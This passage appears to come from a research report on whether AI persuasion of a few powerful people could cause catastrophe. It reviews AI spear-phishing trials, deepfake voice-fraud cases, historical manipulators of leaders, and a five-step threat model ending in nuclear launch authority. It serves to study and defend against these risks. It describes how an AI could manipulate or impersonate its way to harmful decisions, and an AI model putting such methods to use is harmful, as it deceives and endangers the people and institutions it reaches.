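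Ethics is the first obstacle. Akbulut and colleagues state that causing real harm in such an experiment would be indefensible, so they used small sums and explained the deception afterwards. Researchers could fake a larger sacrifice, but the target would have to believe it was real, perhaps for months, and deceiving someone for that long about something important can itself be harmful. Asking for consent makes the test safer but tells the target what to expect. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, writes that Google DeepMind is exploring how to ethically test higher-stakes situations, such as conversations about deeply held personal beliefs.

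Sample size is almost as serious a problem. To be 95% confident that a model's chance of success is below 1% per target, researchers would need about 300 targets and no successes. There are only about 200 heads of government, and any who volunteered would probably be less guarded than the rest. Ordinary tests have a milder version of this problem. With 610 people divided as in the Gemini test, and about half of the card readers taking some action, researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 12 percentage points or more.

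As a partial substitute, researchers could raise the stakes in steps, from a pound to a week's wages, and see how quickly the AI's influence declines. They would still have to guess what happens at higher stakes, and people may think about a career or a war differently from any sum of money. Researchers could also warn participants and pay them to resist, which would come closer to Barnes's proposed test, in which people know that the AI may be lying to them.

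Another approach is to test the skills a persuader would need, such as discovering what a secretive person wants, hiding its own aim, and keeping someone's trust for weeks. A model's failure at any necessary skill would be reassuring, provided the researchers had tried hard to get its best performance. OpenAI treats any one-time test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users keep finding better ways to prompt and equip it. Even a model that succeeded at each skill separately might not be able to combine them against a real person.

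Criminals who run phone scams test persuasion in ways that no ethics committee would approve. Their targets have not volunteered and can lose a great deal of money. However, victims are much more likely to become known than people who hung up.

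## Phishing trials and deepfake fraud cases

Fraud is the best-documented form of AI influence on people who never chose to use AI. Powerful people can be deceived too. In 2026 it cost an Italian bank tens of millions of euros after fraudsters deceived its chairman. But fraudsters mostly succeed by impersonating someone the target already trusts, rather than by changing the target's convictions, and a phone call to the real person could have prevented the largest losses.

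### Who clicks on an AI-written email

Phishing emails try to trick people into clicking a link, sending money or giving access. Spear phishing emails are written for one particular person. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI could carry out every step of spear phishing. The researchers' software gathered information about each target, built a profile of the person's likely weaknesses and sent a personalised email. The researchers assigned each of 101 participants to one of four kinds of email and counted how many clicked the link.

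| Kind of email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing | 12% |
| Spear phishing by human experts | 54% |
| Spear phishing by AI alone | 54% |
| Spear phishing by AI with human help | 56% |

These figures are rough. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 25 people, and the true rate for AI alone could be from about 35% to 73%. The true rates for AI and the experts could therefore differ by more than 25 percentage points in either direction. The gap between AI and ordinary phishing is too large to be chance, but much of it probably comes from personalisation, since human experts got the same result. AI mainly saved labour, because an expert has to research each target and software can do it for thousands.

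A later trial supports this reading. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), researchers sent one to three AI-written emails to each of 108 older people recruited through two seniors' organisations in California. About 11% clicked. These emails came from templates, and the click rate was close to the 12% for ordinary phishing in the earlier trial. The two trials used different emails and participants of different ages, so the match may be a coincidence. Still, fluent AI writing alone doesn't seem to get half of people to click.

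Personalisation seems to matter far more here than in political persuasion, where it added only 0.4 points in the levers study. This is probably because an argument about taxes makes sense to almost anybody, while an email about changes to a conference schedule fools only someone who is going to the conference. Personal details make a request look expected. A profile of a minister might therefore be more useful to an impersonator than to someone trying to persuade the minister with arguments.

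A click is also easy to obtain, because it takes a second, feels routine and has no obvious downside. The trials did not test how many people would go on to hand over a password or money, and that share must be lower. For ethical reasons, *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) asked participants to rate how suspicious various emails looked instead of trying to deceive them, but someone can find an email plausible and still ignore it.

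### The video call in Hong Kong

Criminals have gone much further than the trials. In January 2024, an employee at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a confidential transaction that appeared to come from the firm's chief financial officer. The message made him suspicious, according to Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026), but he then joined a video conference in which the chief financial officer seemed to confirm the request. The officer and the other colleagues on the call were deepfakes. The employee made 15 transfers totalling about $25 million and discovered the fraud only when he contacted head office afterwards.

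He was right to doubt the message, but the deepfake convinced him because he treated seeing his colleagues as a check on the message, when the same fraudsters had sent him both. The firm would have lost nothing if he had called head office before the first transfer instead of after the last.

Knowing someone well may not help much in spotting a deepfake of them. The security journalist Danny Palmer describes a friend who posted a real video of himself beside a deepfake one (Palmer, 2026, *The Hundred Million Dollar Heist and the Growing Problem of Deepfake Attacks*). Palmer had known him for decades but did not find it easy to tell which was which.

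### Fake officials and a fake chief executive

In May 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that someone had impersonated Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, in messages and calls to senators, governors and business executives. Some heard a voice that sounded like hers. The impersonator asked for a list of people the president might pardon and, in another request, for a cash transfer. The calls did not come from Wiles's number, and some recipients became suspicious when the caller asked things about Donald Trump that she would have known. No loss became public.

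A few weeks later, someone used AI to imitate the voice and writing style of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. According to a State Department cable that the Washington Post obtained, the impostor contacted at least three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress through the messaging app Signal, and left voicemails for at least two of them. The department believed the impostor wanted information or access to accounts. An American official told reporters the attempts had failed and were not very sophisticated.

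These cases show that a stranger with a cloned voice can get a message to powerful people's phones, bypassing the staff who would normally read it first, but not that the stranger can get much from those people. The targets could also easily check whether a message was real, because each had other ways to reach Wiles or Rubio.

In July 2024, someone impersonating Ferrari's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, tried to deceive another executive at the carmaker, Bloomberg reported. The executive received WhatsApp messages about a secret acquisition that seemed to come from Vigna, then a call in a good imitation of Vigna's southern Italian accent, asking for help with a currency transaction. The executive asked which book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. Ferrari lost nothing. The question worked because only the two men knew the answer, so it would be a weaker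 check against someone who had read their messages.

### The Fideuram fraud

The most serious well-documented case of 2026 involved Fideuram, the private bank of the Intesa Sanpaolo group, which manages about €450 billion. On 23 February, its chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as Carlo Messina, the group's chief executive. *Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026), which draws on a Milan court's seizure decree, reports that the message came from a number Molesini did not recognise, but that its tone and references were familiar. The impostor said the group was urgently buying a foreign bank, and that the payments had to go through Fideuram to keep the deal secret.

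Someone posing as a partner at an international law firm then telephoned Molesini, who knew the real lawyer and recognised his voice. The fraudsters had cloned it, according to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026). The fake lawyer supplied a confidentiality agreement, a power of attorney that seemed to come from the group's leadership, and payment instructions on the firm's letterhead.

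The fraudsters also prepared Fideuram's head of finance. He received a WhatsApp message, apparently from the bank's own chief executive, saying that Molesini would soon ask him for urgent and confidential transfers. When Molesini did ask, the request seemed to confirm the message.

Over three days, Fideuram made 11 transfers worth €95.2 million. It sent the first €5 million to Portugal on the day of the first message, and €42.6 million to Hong Kong two days later. Williams says the Portuguese bank then warned Fideuram that the payments looked suspicious, but Reuters' sources say Fideuram itself had noticed irregularities (Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say*, 2026). Fideuram recovered the Hong Kong money, and the authorities blocked another €13.1 million in Portugal. That leaves about €39.5 million missing, or €36 million according to Reuters' sources.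 Molesini resigned in March, citing personal reasons, and is not under investigation.

Molesini would have stopped the fraud if he had called Messina's usual number before the first transfer. He had a reason to call, since the message had come from an unknown number. But the request was plausible. Il Post notes that sums close to €100 million are normal for this kind of transaction, and this one was about 0.02% of what Fideuram manages.

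The cloned voice was only one part of the scheme, and nobody has shown that the fraud would have failed without it. Impersonation cost the Italian engineering group Maire Tecnimont €18 million before convincing voice clones were widely available. Even so, Molesini thought he was speaking to someone he knew and heard the right voice, which a human impostor would have struggled to imitate. il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l'IA truffate tre banche* (2026) reports two more cases of Italian banks losing money this way, involving about €24 million and €2 million.

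### The "Lawyer Call" script

In November 2026, American prosecutors charged three men over a similar scheme that allegedly took about $129 million. The men were arrested in Spain and the UK (US Department of Justice, 2026, *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence*), and the United States is seeking their extradition. No court has yet tested the allegations.

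According to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), the group targeted thousands of companies over more than a year and a half, and often began with the accounting department. An employee would get an email from the supposed chief executive about a confidential deal, then a phone or video call with the executive's cloned voice and sometimes image. A fake lawyer would then tell the employee where to send the money.

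Nothing in the allegations requires superhuman persuasion in either sense, although the Department of Justice calls the technology "super intelligence". AI supplied the voices and faces, but a person seems to have devised much of the psychological manipulation. One defendant allegedly kept a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call". Brinsa's *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* quotes the script's reply to employees who ask whether anyone else has signed the confidentiality agreement. The lawyer was to say that the chief executive had expected the question, and that nobody else had signed yet. After that, an employee who asked a colleague for advice would seem to be disobeying the boss.

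An employee at a New York investment bank authorised a payment of about $2.85 million, but the back office stopped it, for reasons not given in the indictment. A month later, a bank in Rhode Island lost about $2.68 million to the same approach. Both employees believed the story, but the New York bank avoided the loss because someone who had not been on the call could still block the payment.

The case also allows a very rough estimate of q, the chance of success with each target. If the average successful fraud took $2.7 million, $129 million would mean about 48 successes. If "thousands" of companies means 3,000, about 1.6% of the attempts succeeded. At that rate, a fraudster who approached twenty similar companies would have about a 28% chance of deceiving at least one. The real figures could easily be several times higher or lower, and the fraudsters were seeking money, not a decision about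 war. But the estimate shows how fraud can be profitable even if nearly every target refuses.

### What the official loss figures can show

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its report for 2025. It received 22,364 of them, out of more than a million complaints in total, according to SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026). The table combines the totals from that article with the investment scam figures from iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The last row is the difference between the other two.

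| Type of crime | Reported losses | Losses linked to AI | Share linked to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All online crime | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4% |
| Investment scams | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7% |
| Everything else | $12.3 billion | $261 million | 2% |

About 70% of the AI-linked losses therefore came from investment scams, which usually target ordinary savers. Frauds like those on Arup and Fideuram are classed as business email compromise, which cost victims $3 billion in 2025, according to IC3. Even if all the remaining AI-linked losses came from business email compromise, they would make up less than 9% of that $3 billion.

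The true share could be much higher, because the count depends on complaints that mention AI, and a bookkeeper who pays a false invoice cannot tell whether a language model wrote the email. The FBI acknowledges that its figures may be too low. However, some complaints may mention AI for other reasons, such as the victim having invested in a fake AI company. Even a perfect count of frauds that used AI would not show how much AI increased losses, since some of the criminals would have stolen the money without it.

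The average AI-linked complaint involved about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. Investment scams make up most of the AI-linked losses, and they tend to involve large losses with or without AI, so the higher average doesn't mean that AI doubles what a fraudster can take.

### Borrowed trust

None of these fraudsters needed to change what their targets wanted. Molesini presumably already believed that he should help the head of his group with an important deal, so he helped once the fraudsters had deceived him about who was asking. Similarly, a phishing email can get someone to click a link to a conference schedule without making them value conferences more.

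Despite the enormous losses, these cases are weak evidence of superhuman persuasion in the strong sense, because the victims did not realise the money would be lost. The businessman Massimo Moratti, former president of the football club Inter Milan, came a little closer to a knowing sacrifice. In 2025, fraudsters used an AI imitation of the Italian defence minister's voice to ask him for money to free hostages who did not exist, and he sent nearly €1 million of his own. But they had promised that the Bank of Italy would reimburse him, so he probably saw the payment as a loan to his country. The authorities later recovered nearly all of the money.

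An impersonator exploits trust that someone else spent years building. A cloned voice won Molesini's confidence at once, while an unknown AI would have needed weeks or months of good advice to win as much. But the trust disappears as soon as the real person speaks. The deception at Fideuram lasted two days. Keeping a minister loyal to a secret plan for a year through impersonation would be hard, because the minister would keep meeting the real person.

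Deepfake fraud relies on impersonating someone the victim already trusts, so calling that person back can expose it. An AI adviser has to earn a leader's trust itself, and if the leader calls back to ask whether its advice is genuine, it will confirm that it is. The success of deepfake fraud is therefore weak evidence of how well an AI could argue a leader into a bad decision, and the defences that stop fraud may not stop bad advice.

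The distinction between impersonation and persuasion matters less if the attacker needs only one quick action. A general who obeys a fake order does as much damage as one whom an AI has convinced. An impostor could also pose as a trusted aide and give a leader false information. The leader would then reason from that information and act on sincere conviction.

### From staff to leaders

Molesini's high rank did not protect him and may have made the fraud easier. His head of finance acted on an instruction from the chairman that a junior employee could not have given. A fraudster who deceives a senior person also gains that person's authority over subordinates.

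However, the frauds that caused large losses had features that are less common at the top of a government. At Arup and Fideuram, the impostors posed as people whom the target would normally obey or help. A president has no superior to impersonate. An impostor could still pose as an ally, minister or intelligence officer, but the foreign ministers whom the fake Rubio contacted didn't have to obey him. The requests were also of a kind that the victims handled at work. A fake transfer request can seem routine to a finance department that regularly moves large sums, but an order to attack another country can't pass as routine.

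Leaders also give impostors more material to work with. Il Post notes that fraudsters can build a voice clone from interviews, conferences and company videos, and few voices are easier to find online than a head of government's. This makes leaders easier to impersonate, which mainly endangers their subordinates and allies.

The trials don't show how much harder leaders are to deceive, because none of them recruited leaders and because a leader who clicks a link may still refuse a larger request. Molesini's mistake shows that a bank chairman can be deceived, but the success rate could be 1 in 5 or 1 in 5,000, since nobody knows how many other chairmen received a similar message and deleted it.

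### How checks limit the damage

The most useful check is to call the supposed sender on a number the organisation already has. It works however good the deepfake is, because it doesn't depend on spotting flaws in a voice or a face. But people have to remember to call when someone they respect is telling them to hurry and keep quiet. The "Lawyer Call" script relied on that pressure. Employees wouldn't have to justify their doubts if a rule required a call for every large payment to a new account, even when the chief executive is on the line.

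Requiring two approvals adds little protection unless the approvers check separately. Suppose each of two managers would accept a fake request 10% of the time. If they decide independently, both accept it 1% of the time. But if the second manager approves 80% of the requests the first has accepted, the fraud succeeds 8% of the time, only slightly less often than with one approver. At Fideuram, the fraudsters exploited this by contacting both men, so that each man's belief seemed to support the other's. The second approver should therefore confirm the payment with information that neither the caller nor the first approver supplied.

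AI can also help defenders. In the trial by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected well over 90% of phishing emails, including some that had fooled people, with few false alarms. But the Fideuram fraud began on WhatsApp, where a bank's email filter would not have detected it.

Delays and limits reduce losses even when everyone believes the fraudster's story. Fideuram sent only €5 million on the first day, and the warning came two days later. If the bank had held all further payments to new foreign accounts for 48 hours, it might have kept most of the money, though the later transfers may be what alerted the Portuguese bank. The quick alarm also helped after the transfers, because other banks could still freeze or return more than half of the total, whereas few political or military decisions can be reversed.

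A call-back to verify identity does nothing against an AI that persuades by argument. A second approver can still help, but only if that person hears the case separately, has time to look for what the case leaves out, and is free to refuse.

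## Historical cases of leaders influenced by one adviser or fraudster

Powerful people have made serious mistakes under the influence of a single adviser or fraudster. In the five cases below, the persuader mostly succeeded by offering something the leader already wanted, and seldom had to win an argument. Researchers have not run persuasion experiments on leaders, so history is the best evidence of how leaders respond to persuasion, but it can't show how often attempts to persuade them succeed.

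### Rasputin and the Russian imperial couple

Grigorii Rasputin was a Siberian peasant with a reputation as a holy man. Two grand duchesses presented him to Tsar Nicholas II and Empress Alexandra in 1905 and 1906, according to *Siberia to St Petersburg*, an entry in the First World War encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. The couple's only son had haemophilia, and several times his bleeding stopped after Rasputin arrived. This may have been coincidence, or Rasputin may have helped by calming the boy. Alexandra believed that his prayers kept her son alive.

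Rasputin also met a political need. Much of the country had risen against Nicholas in 1905, and Rasputin was a peasant who revered him. The historian Douglas Smith, quoted in News Sniffer's *‘Rasputin’ Unravels the Myths of the ‘Mad Monk’*, writes that Rasputin told the tsar "just what he wanted to hear", which was to trust in God and demand obedience. Nicholas and Alexandra had been looking for someone like him. In *How author Douglas Smith discovered the real Rasputin* (Maclean's), Smith describes their earlier attachment to a French mystic, Philippe, who told Alexandra when he left that another friend would come.

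Many people objected to Rasputin's influence. Vladimir Kokovtsov, a prime minister, warned Nicholas about him in 1912 and fell out of favour. Smith found that senior police officials invented a story about Rasputin exposing himself in a Moscow restaurant, hoping Nicholas would send him away. One reason Nicholas kept him was to avoid upsetting his wife. Orlando Figes, reviewing Smith's biography in The New York Review of Books, quotes the tsar as preferring "ten Rasputins" to one of her hysterical fits.

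Historians disagree about how much Rasputin changed government policy. In the standard account, he and Alexandra ran the government from 1915, when Nicholas left to command the army, and chose a series of disastrous ministers. The historian Dominic Lieven finds no evidence that Rasputin had a significant political role outside church affairs. He attributes the bad appointments to a shortage of administrators who supported the autocracy and could work with parliament. Smith says that Alexandra passed on Rasputin's advice about everything from ministers to grain shipments, but that Nicholas almost never took it.

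The tsar's letters contain evidence both for and against Rasputin's influence. In September 1916, Rasputin wanted Alexander Protopopov to become interior minister. In *Tsar Nicholas to Tsaritsa Alexandra letters*, Nicholas replied to his wife, Alexandra, that "our Friend's opinions of people are sometimes very strange" and that he needed to think. The next day he telegraphed: "It shall be done." But the chairman of the parliament had also recommended Protopopov, though for a different ministry. In November, Nicholas appointed a prime minister whom Rasputin and Alexandra opposed. Weeks later, he thanked Alexandra for her strength during their difficult days together, when she had persuaded him to keep Protopopov.

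A group of noblemen murdered Rasputin that December, hoping to save the monarchy. According to Figes, the murder made Nicholas more determined to resist reform, and revolution overthrew him within months.

### Lysenko under Stalin and Khrushchev

Trofim Lysenko was a Soviet agronomist from a peasant family who rejected genetics and believed that plants could pass on traits they acquired from their surroundings. Newspapers made him famous in the late 1920s. His best-known technique was vernalization, chilling damp seed so that farmers could sow winter wheat in spring.

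Trofim Lysenko promised better wheat when Stalin badly needed it. Stalin had forced peasants onto collective farms, harvests had collapsed, and millions of people starved in 1932 and 1933. Plant breeders usually needed about ten years to produce a new variety of wheat, but Lysenko promised one in less than three. When he attacked his scientific opponents at a farming congress in 1935, Stalin called out, "Bravo, Comrade Lysenko, bravo!" Lysenko became president of the national academy of agricultural sciences in 1938. The geneticist Nikolai Vavilov, who had encouraged Lysenko early on and later opposed him, died in prison in 1943.

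In 1948 Yuri Zhdanov, who headed the Communist Party's science department, publicly criticised Trofim Lysenko. Lysenko complained to Stalin, who took his side and personally edited the speech in which Lysenko condemned genetics that August. The Soviet agricultural academy then declared genetics discredited. Over the whole campaign against genetics, more than 3,000 biologists lost their jobs or went to prison.

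It is less clear that Lysenko persuaded Stalin of anything. Stalin had written favourably about the inheritance of acquired characteristics in 1906, when Lysenko was a child. The historian David Joravsky emphasises officials' desperation for quick farming results, rather than Marxist theory. Nikolai Krementsov connects the 1948 decision with the start of the Cold War, when Stalin wanted to separate Soviet science from Western science. Kirill Rossianov's study of the edited speech shows that Stalin was in control. Where Lysenko had written that all science reflects class interests, Stalin wrote "Ha-ha-ha" in the margin and asked about mathematics. Stalin may therefore have used Lysenko as much as he took his advice.

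Lysenko's influence outlasted Stalin. About 300 scientists signed a letter against him in 1955, and he resigned as the academy's president the next year. But Nikita Khrushchev, who cared deeply about farming and was impressed by Lysenko's demonstrations, helped him return to the post in 1961. In 1964, the separate Academy of Sciences, whose members voted in secret, rejected one of Lysenko's allies after the physicist Andrei Sakharov spoke against him. Khrushchev was furious, but his colleagues removed him from power that October. Lysenko lost control of his genetics institute a few months later.

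### Choi Soon-sil and President Park

South Korean president Park Geun-hye's relationship with Choi Soon-sil began with Choi's father, Choi Tae-min, who led a small religious sect. He contacted Park after a gunman killed her mother in 1974, and reportedly told her that her mother had appeared to him in dreams. Park was in her early twenties and had just taken over her mother's duties as first lady. In 1979, the head of the intelligence service shot and killed her father, the military ruler Park Chung-hee.

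Choi Tae-min died in 1994, but his daughter, Choi Soon-sil, remained Park's confidante. When Park became president in 2013, she had known the Choi family for almost 40 years. Park had no husband or children and was distant from her brother and sister. In 1990, they had written to the president at the time, asking him to free her from Choi Tae-min's influence. In 2014, a leaked report by a police officer in the presidential office alleged that Choi Soon-sil's former husband was meddling in government. Prosecutors charged the officer over the leak.

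In October 2016, the broadcaster JTBC reported that it had found drafts of presidential speeches on a tablet linked to Choi, who held no public office. Park apologised the next day and said she had asked an old friend for help. Parliament impeached her in December by 234 votes to 56, and all eight judges of the Constitutional Court voted to remove her in March 2017. The court found that she had passed confidential documents to Choi and abused her power for Choi's benefit, including by getting large companies to fund two foundations that Choi controlled. Criminal courts later sent both women to prison.

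The court did not accept every accusation. For example, it found too little evidence that Park had improperly removed culture ministry officials for obstructing Choi. No one proved the rumours that Choi had decided policy toward North Korea. The firmest evidence concerns favours, documents and speeches, so the case shows more clearly how far a leader will go for a trusted friend than how an adviser can change a leader's mind.

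### The fake French defence minister

From 2015, fraudsters impersonated Jean-Yves Le Drian, then France's defence minister, and asked wealthy and powerful people for money. They usually said it was to ransom hostages in Syria, which France could not do openly because it officially refuses to pay ransoms. Someone posing as a member of Le Drian's staff called first to arrange a conversation with the "minister", according to the BBC's *The fake French minister in a silicone mask who stole millions*.

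When one target demanded to see the minister, the gang bought a silicone mask. A man wearing it appeared on Skype, sitting behind a desk with flags, in poor light and over a deliberately bad connection. The 2025 fraud against Massimo Moratti used much the same story, but with an AI-generated voice instead of a mask.

The Aga Khan, leader of the Ismaili Muslims, agreed quickly. In March 2016 he ordered five transfers worth almost €20 million, of which €7.7 million seems to have reached the fraudsters (The Irish Times' *Aga Khan among victims of audacious French ‘scam of the century’*). Corinne Mentzelopoulos, who owned the Château Margaux wine estate, sent nearly €6 million after the caller promised that the Bank of France would repay her. She grew suspicious partly because he kept mentioning Czechoslovakia, which no longer existed, but she cancelled the transfers too late (The Irish Times'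 *How fraudster who wore silicone mask of French minister stole millions*).

The Turkish businessman Inan Kirac also paid. The Irish Times' trial report puts his loss at several million euros, while DW's *France* (2020) puts it at €42 million.

Most of the targets weren't fooled. One African president noticed that the caller addressed him with the formal *vous*, although he and the real Le Drian used the familiar *tu*. The Irish Times identifies the president as Ali Bongo of Gabon, and the BBC as Macky Sall of Senegal. When Le Drian took legal action over calls to several African leaders, his office said they had all checked with it and none had fallen for the story (Modern Ghana's *Conmen impersonate French defence chief in fake ransom scam*). The wine producer Guy-Petrus Lignac came closer to agreeing, and later said of the caller that "maybe if he had asked for less money, I might have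 said yes".

A Paris court sentenced the ringleader, Gilbert Chikli, to 11 years in prison in 2020, and an appeal court reduced this to 10 (Courthouse News). He already had a conviction for impersonating company bosses in 2005 and 2006.

### Theranos and its eminent board

Elizabeth Holmes founded the American company Theranos in 2003, at 19, and falsely claimed that its machines could run a wide range of accurate tests on a few drops of blood. Her first board member was Channing Robertson, her former professor at Stanford. In 2011 she met George Shultz, a former secretary of state who was then 90. He soon joined the board and helped her recruit others, including Henry Kissinger, the former defence secretary William Perry, and later General James Mattis. These men had almost no experience with blood tests, having spent their careers largely in diplomacy and defence.

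Holmes offered them a part in what looked like a great medical advance. In return, their names made the company look trustworthy. This mattered more to her than their votes, because her shares gave her control. Theranos raised more than $700 million, and investors valued it at $9 billion at its peak.

Shultz's grandson Tyler worked at Theranos, concluded that its tests were unreliable, and told him so in 2014, but Shultz believed Holmes. Tyler became a source for John Carreyrou, whose Wall Street Journal articles began exposing the company in October 2015. Theranos closed in 2018. In 2022, a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her of defrauding patients, and a judge sentenced her to more than 11 years in prison.

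Carreyrou's book *Bad Blood* describes two more cases of Holmes persuading people in power. In 2008, an earlier board decided to replace her as chief executive, and she talked the directors out of it in about two hours. A few years later, she won over Mattis, then still a serving general, who wanted to try the machines in Afghanistan. But she also needed the consent of a lieutenant colonel who dealt with medical regulation and judged the proposal independently. The lieutenant colonel insisted that Theranos follow the rules for unapproved devices, and the army never used the machines there.

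### Trust, isolation and welcome messages

| Persuader | Time needed to gain trust | What the target wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Rasputin | A few years | A healthy heir and loyal peasants |
| Lysenko | Several years | Better harvests, quickly |
| Choi Soon-sil | Decades, including her father's friendship | Company and loyalty |
| Fake Le Drian | Hours to days | To save hostages and help France |
| Holmes, with Shultz | Weeks | A part in a medical breakthrough |

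Long-standing trust mattered most when the persuader wanted continuing influence, as Rasputin, Lysenko and Choi did, but it wasn't always necessary. The fake minister needed only a few payments and could rely on the real minister's authority. Holmes won Shultz over quickly, and his reputation then helped her persuade people who trusted him.

Most of the persuaders gained access through someone the target already trusted. Rasputin came through the grand duchesses and Choi through her father, while the fake Le Drian used a fake assistant. An introduction from a trusted person can win a newcomer the trust that would otherwise take years to build.

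The role of isolation is harder to assess. Nicholas and Alexandra kept away from the court, Park had few close relationships, and the fraudsters demanded secrecy. One French executive recognised the Le Drian fraud because he knew the minister. He said that the victims were less familiar with the French system and had few staff around them. But Nicholas, Stalin and Shultz heard clear objections and rejected them.

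Advisers may be unable to protect a leader who already trusts the persuader, because their warnings can seem disloyal or jealous and they may suffer for giving them. The African leaders checked the fake minister's story before they were committed to it, and a single call was enough. Checks therefore seem to work better early, or when the person checking can refuse without the leader's permission, as the lieutenant colonel did.

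All five persuaders offered something their targets welcomed. Rasputin's failures are the best evidence that this mattered, because he had the same access and trust when his advice was unwelcome. In the summer of 1914 he begged Nicholas not to go to war, but Nicholas did so anyway. Similarly, Stalin supported Lysenko's attack on genetics but laughed at his claim that science is class-based.

Still, "telling leaders what they want to hear" is an easy explanation to apply in hindsight. Many courtiers flattered Nicholas, but most did not become his confidants. Historians would have to compare successful flatterers with unsuccessful ones to show that welcome messages cause influence, and few records describe the unsuccessful ones.

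Skill in argument seems to have mattered less than trust and a welcome message, with Holmes as the main exception. Rasputin had little education, and Lysenko's scientific case was weak. Some persuaders did have other personal skills. Smith credits Rasputin with a talent for reading people, and the fraudsters had to improvise on the telephone. None of them had anything like an AI's command of facts, so we can infer little from their careers about whether an AI adviser would have more influence than a human one.

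### What the persuaders caused and what was already happening

The persuaders did not cause all the damage that followed these relationships. Rasputin opposed the war, and he did not cause it, the defeats or the food shortages that preceded the revolution. If Lieven is right, Russia would have had much the same ministers without Rasputin.

Rasputin's reputation may have done more damage than his advice. False rumours that he was Alexandra's lover and a German agent helped destroy respect for the monarchy. Smith searched German archives and found no evidence that he was a spy. A leader can therefore lose authority by seeming to depend on an adviser, even while ignoring most of the advice. Park lost her office partly because of what she had done for Choi, but wilder stories about shamanism and secret rule also added to public anger.

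Lysenko did more direct harm. Soviet genetics lost a generation of researchers, and his complaint to Stalin helped bring about the 1948 ban on the field. But he did not cause the famine of 1932–33, which came from collectivisation and the seizure of grain before he had much power. He also did not create the terror that killed or imprisoned so many of his opponents. The purges reached almost every profession, and police arrested both men who led the agricultural academy between Vavilov's tenure and Lysenko's. Under a different leader, Lysenko might have been a minor crank with a few followers.

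The two frauds are easier to judge. The Aga Khan had no plan to send millions to strangers in China before the fake minister called, so the fraudsters clearly caused that loss. Theranos existed because of Holmes, and it later voided or corrected almost a million test results. It is less certain how much of this harm depended on her winning over the famous directors, since some investors might have invested without them.

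An adviser's share of the blame is least certain in the largest political disasters. Leaders make major decisions for many reasons, and historians can't test what would have happened in Russia in 1916 without Rasputin.

### Why these cases give no success rate

People remember these cases because the persuaders succeeded, so the cases don't show how often such attempts work. Suppose five advisers in a century gained a dangerous hold over a leader. The success rate would be 50% if ten had tried, but 0.05% if 10,000 had tried.

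The record also leaves out successes. Historians might never notice a discreet adviser who avoided scandal, and a leader who realises the mistake has good reason to hide it. Good advice is left out too, because a war that an adviser talked a leader out of is much less memorable than one that happened. The missing failures make leaders look easier to persuade than they are and the missing successes make them look harder to persuade, but nobody knows which gap is larger.

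The Le Drian fraud is unusual because investigators counted failed attempts. The gang approached more than 150 targets, and the courts heard of three who paid, or about 2%. Allowing only for chance, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 0.4% to 6%.

The number of victims is uncertain. George Herald's *Seven to stand trial over French fake politician scam* (2019) put it at four. About 15 people pressed charges, and Le Drian's lawyer thought many more had kept quiet out of embarrassment. If 15 of the 150 targets had paid, the rate would be 10%, but some targets may have hung up and never told anyone, which would make the true rate lower. The rate also comes from requests for money by a supposed minister, so it can't be applied to a foreign policy decision.

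These cases show that wealth, rank and long experience don't make people immune to influence. Shultz had negotiated with the Soviet Union, yet he trusted a young entrepreneur over his own grandson. But a persuader can't necessarily pick any target and succeed, since some of these targets already wanted what the persuader offered. Alexandra was searching for a holy man before Rasputin arrived, and Stalin wanted a scientist who promised quick harvests. The fake Le Drian had 150 targets and could take money from any who believed him, and no head of state is known to have paid.

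## Whether persuading a few powerful people could cause a catastrophe

An AI could cause a catastrophe by persuading a few powerful people, because some irreversible decisions rest with one person whose orders others would probably carry out. But nobody has shown that an AI could talk such a person into one of those decisions. Safeguards are weakest for launching nuclear weapons and strongest for passing an ordinary law.

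### The argument in five steps

The case that the key-person route is dangerous even without help from mass persuasion goes like this:

1. Some decisions that could cause a catastrophe rest with very few people.
2. An AI could reach those people.
3. It could persuade them.
4. Others would carry out their orders.
5. Nobody could undo the result in time.

All five claims have to be true of the same decision. If each had a 50% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance of all five being true would be about 3%. That is low for any one plan, but alarming if the result is a nuclear war.

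| Step | Nuclear launch by a US president | Law passed by a legislature | Decision by the head of an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few people decide | One person | A majority, often in two chambers | One person, whom a board can usually dismiss |
| An AI can reach them | Yes, if the president or close aides use it | Yes, some legislators and their staff use chatbots | Yes, through the company's own models |
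| It can persuade them | Unknown | Unknown, but opponents argue in public | Unknown |
| Others carry out the decision | Probably, if the order seems legal | Usually, unless a court blocks it | Probably, though staff can object or resign |
| Nobody can undo it in time | True | Usually false, because of repeal | True of some decisions, such as publishing a model |

### A nuclear launch

The president is the only person who can order the use of American nuclear weapons. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces this "sole authority" to a policy adopted in 1948, which the Department of Defense reaffirmed in 2024. It also cites a poll in which 61% of Americans were uncomfortable with the president having this authority.

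The US president doesn't need anyone's agreement to order a nuclear strike, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service. Officers have to obey an order only if it is legal, but doubts about legality are more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. In 2017 General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, said he would offer the president alternatives to an illegal nuclear order (Insinna 2017, *Head of US nuke operations would push back on illegal launch order*).

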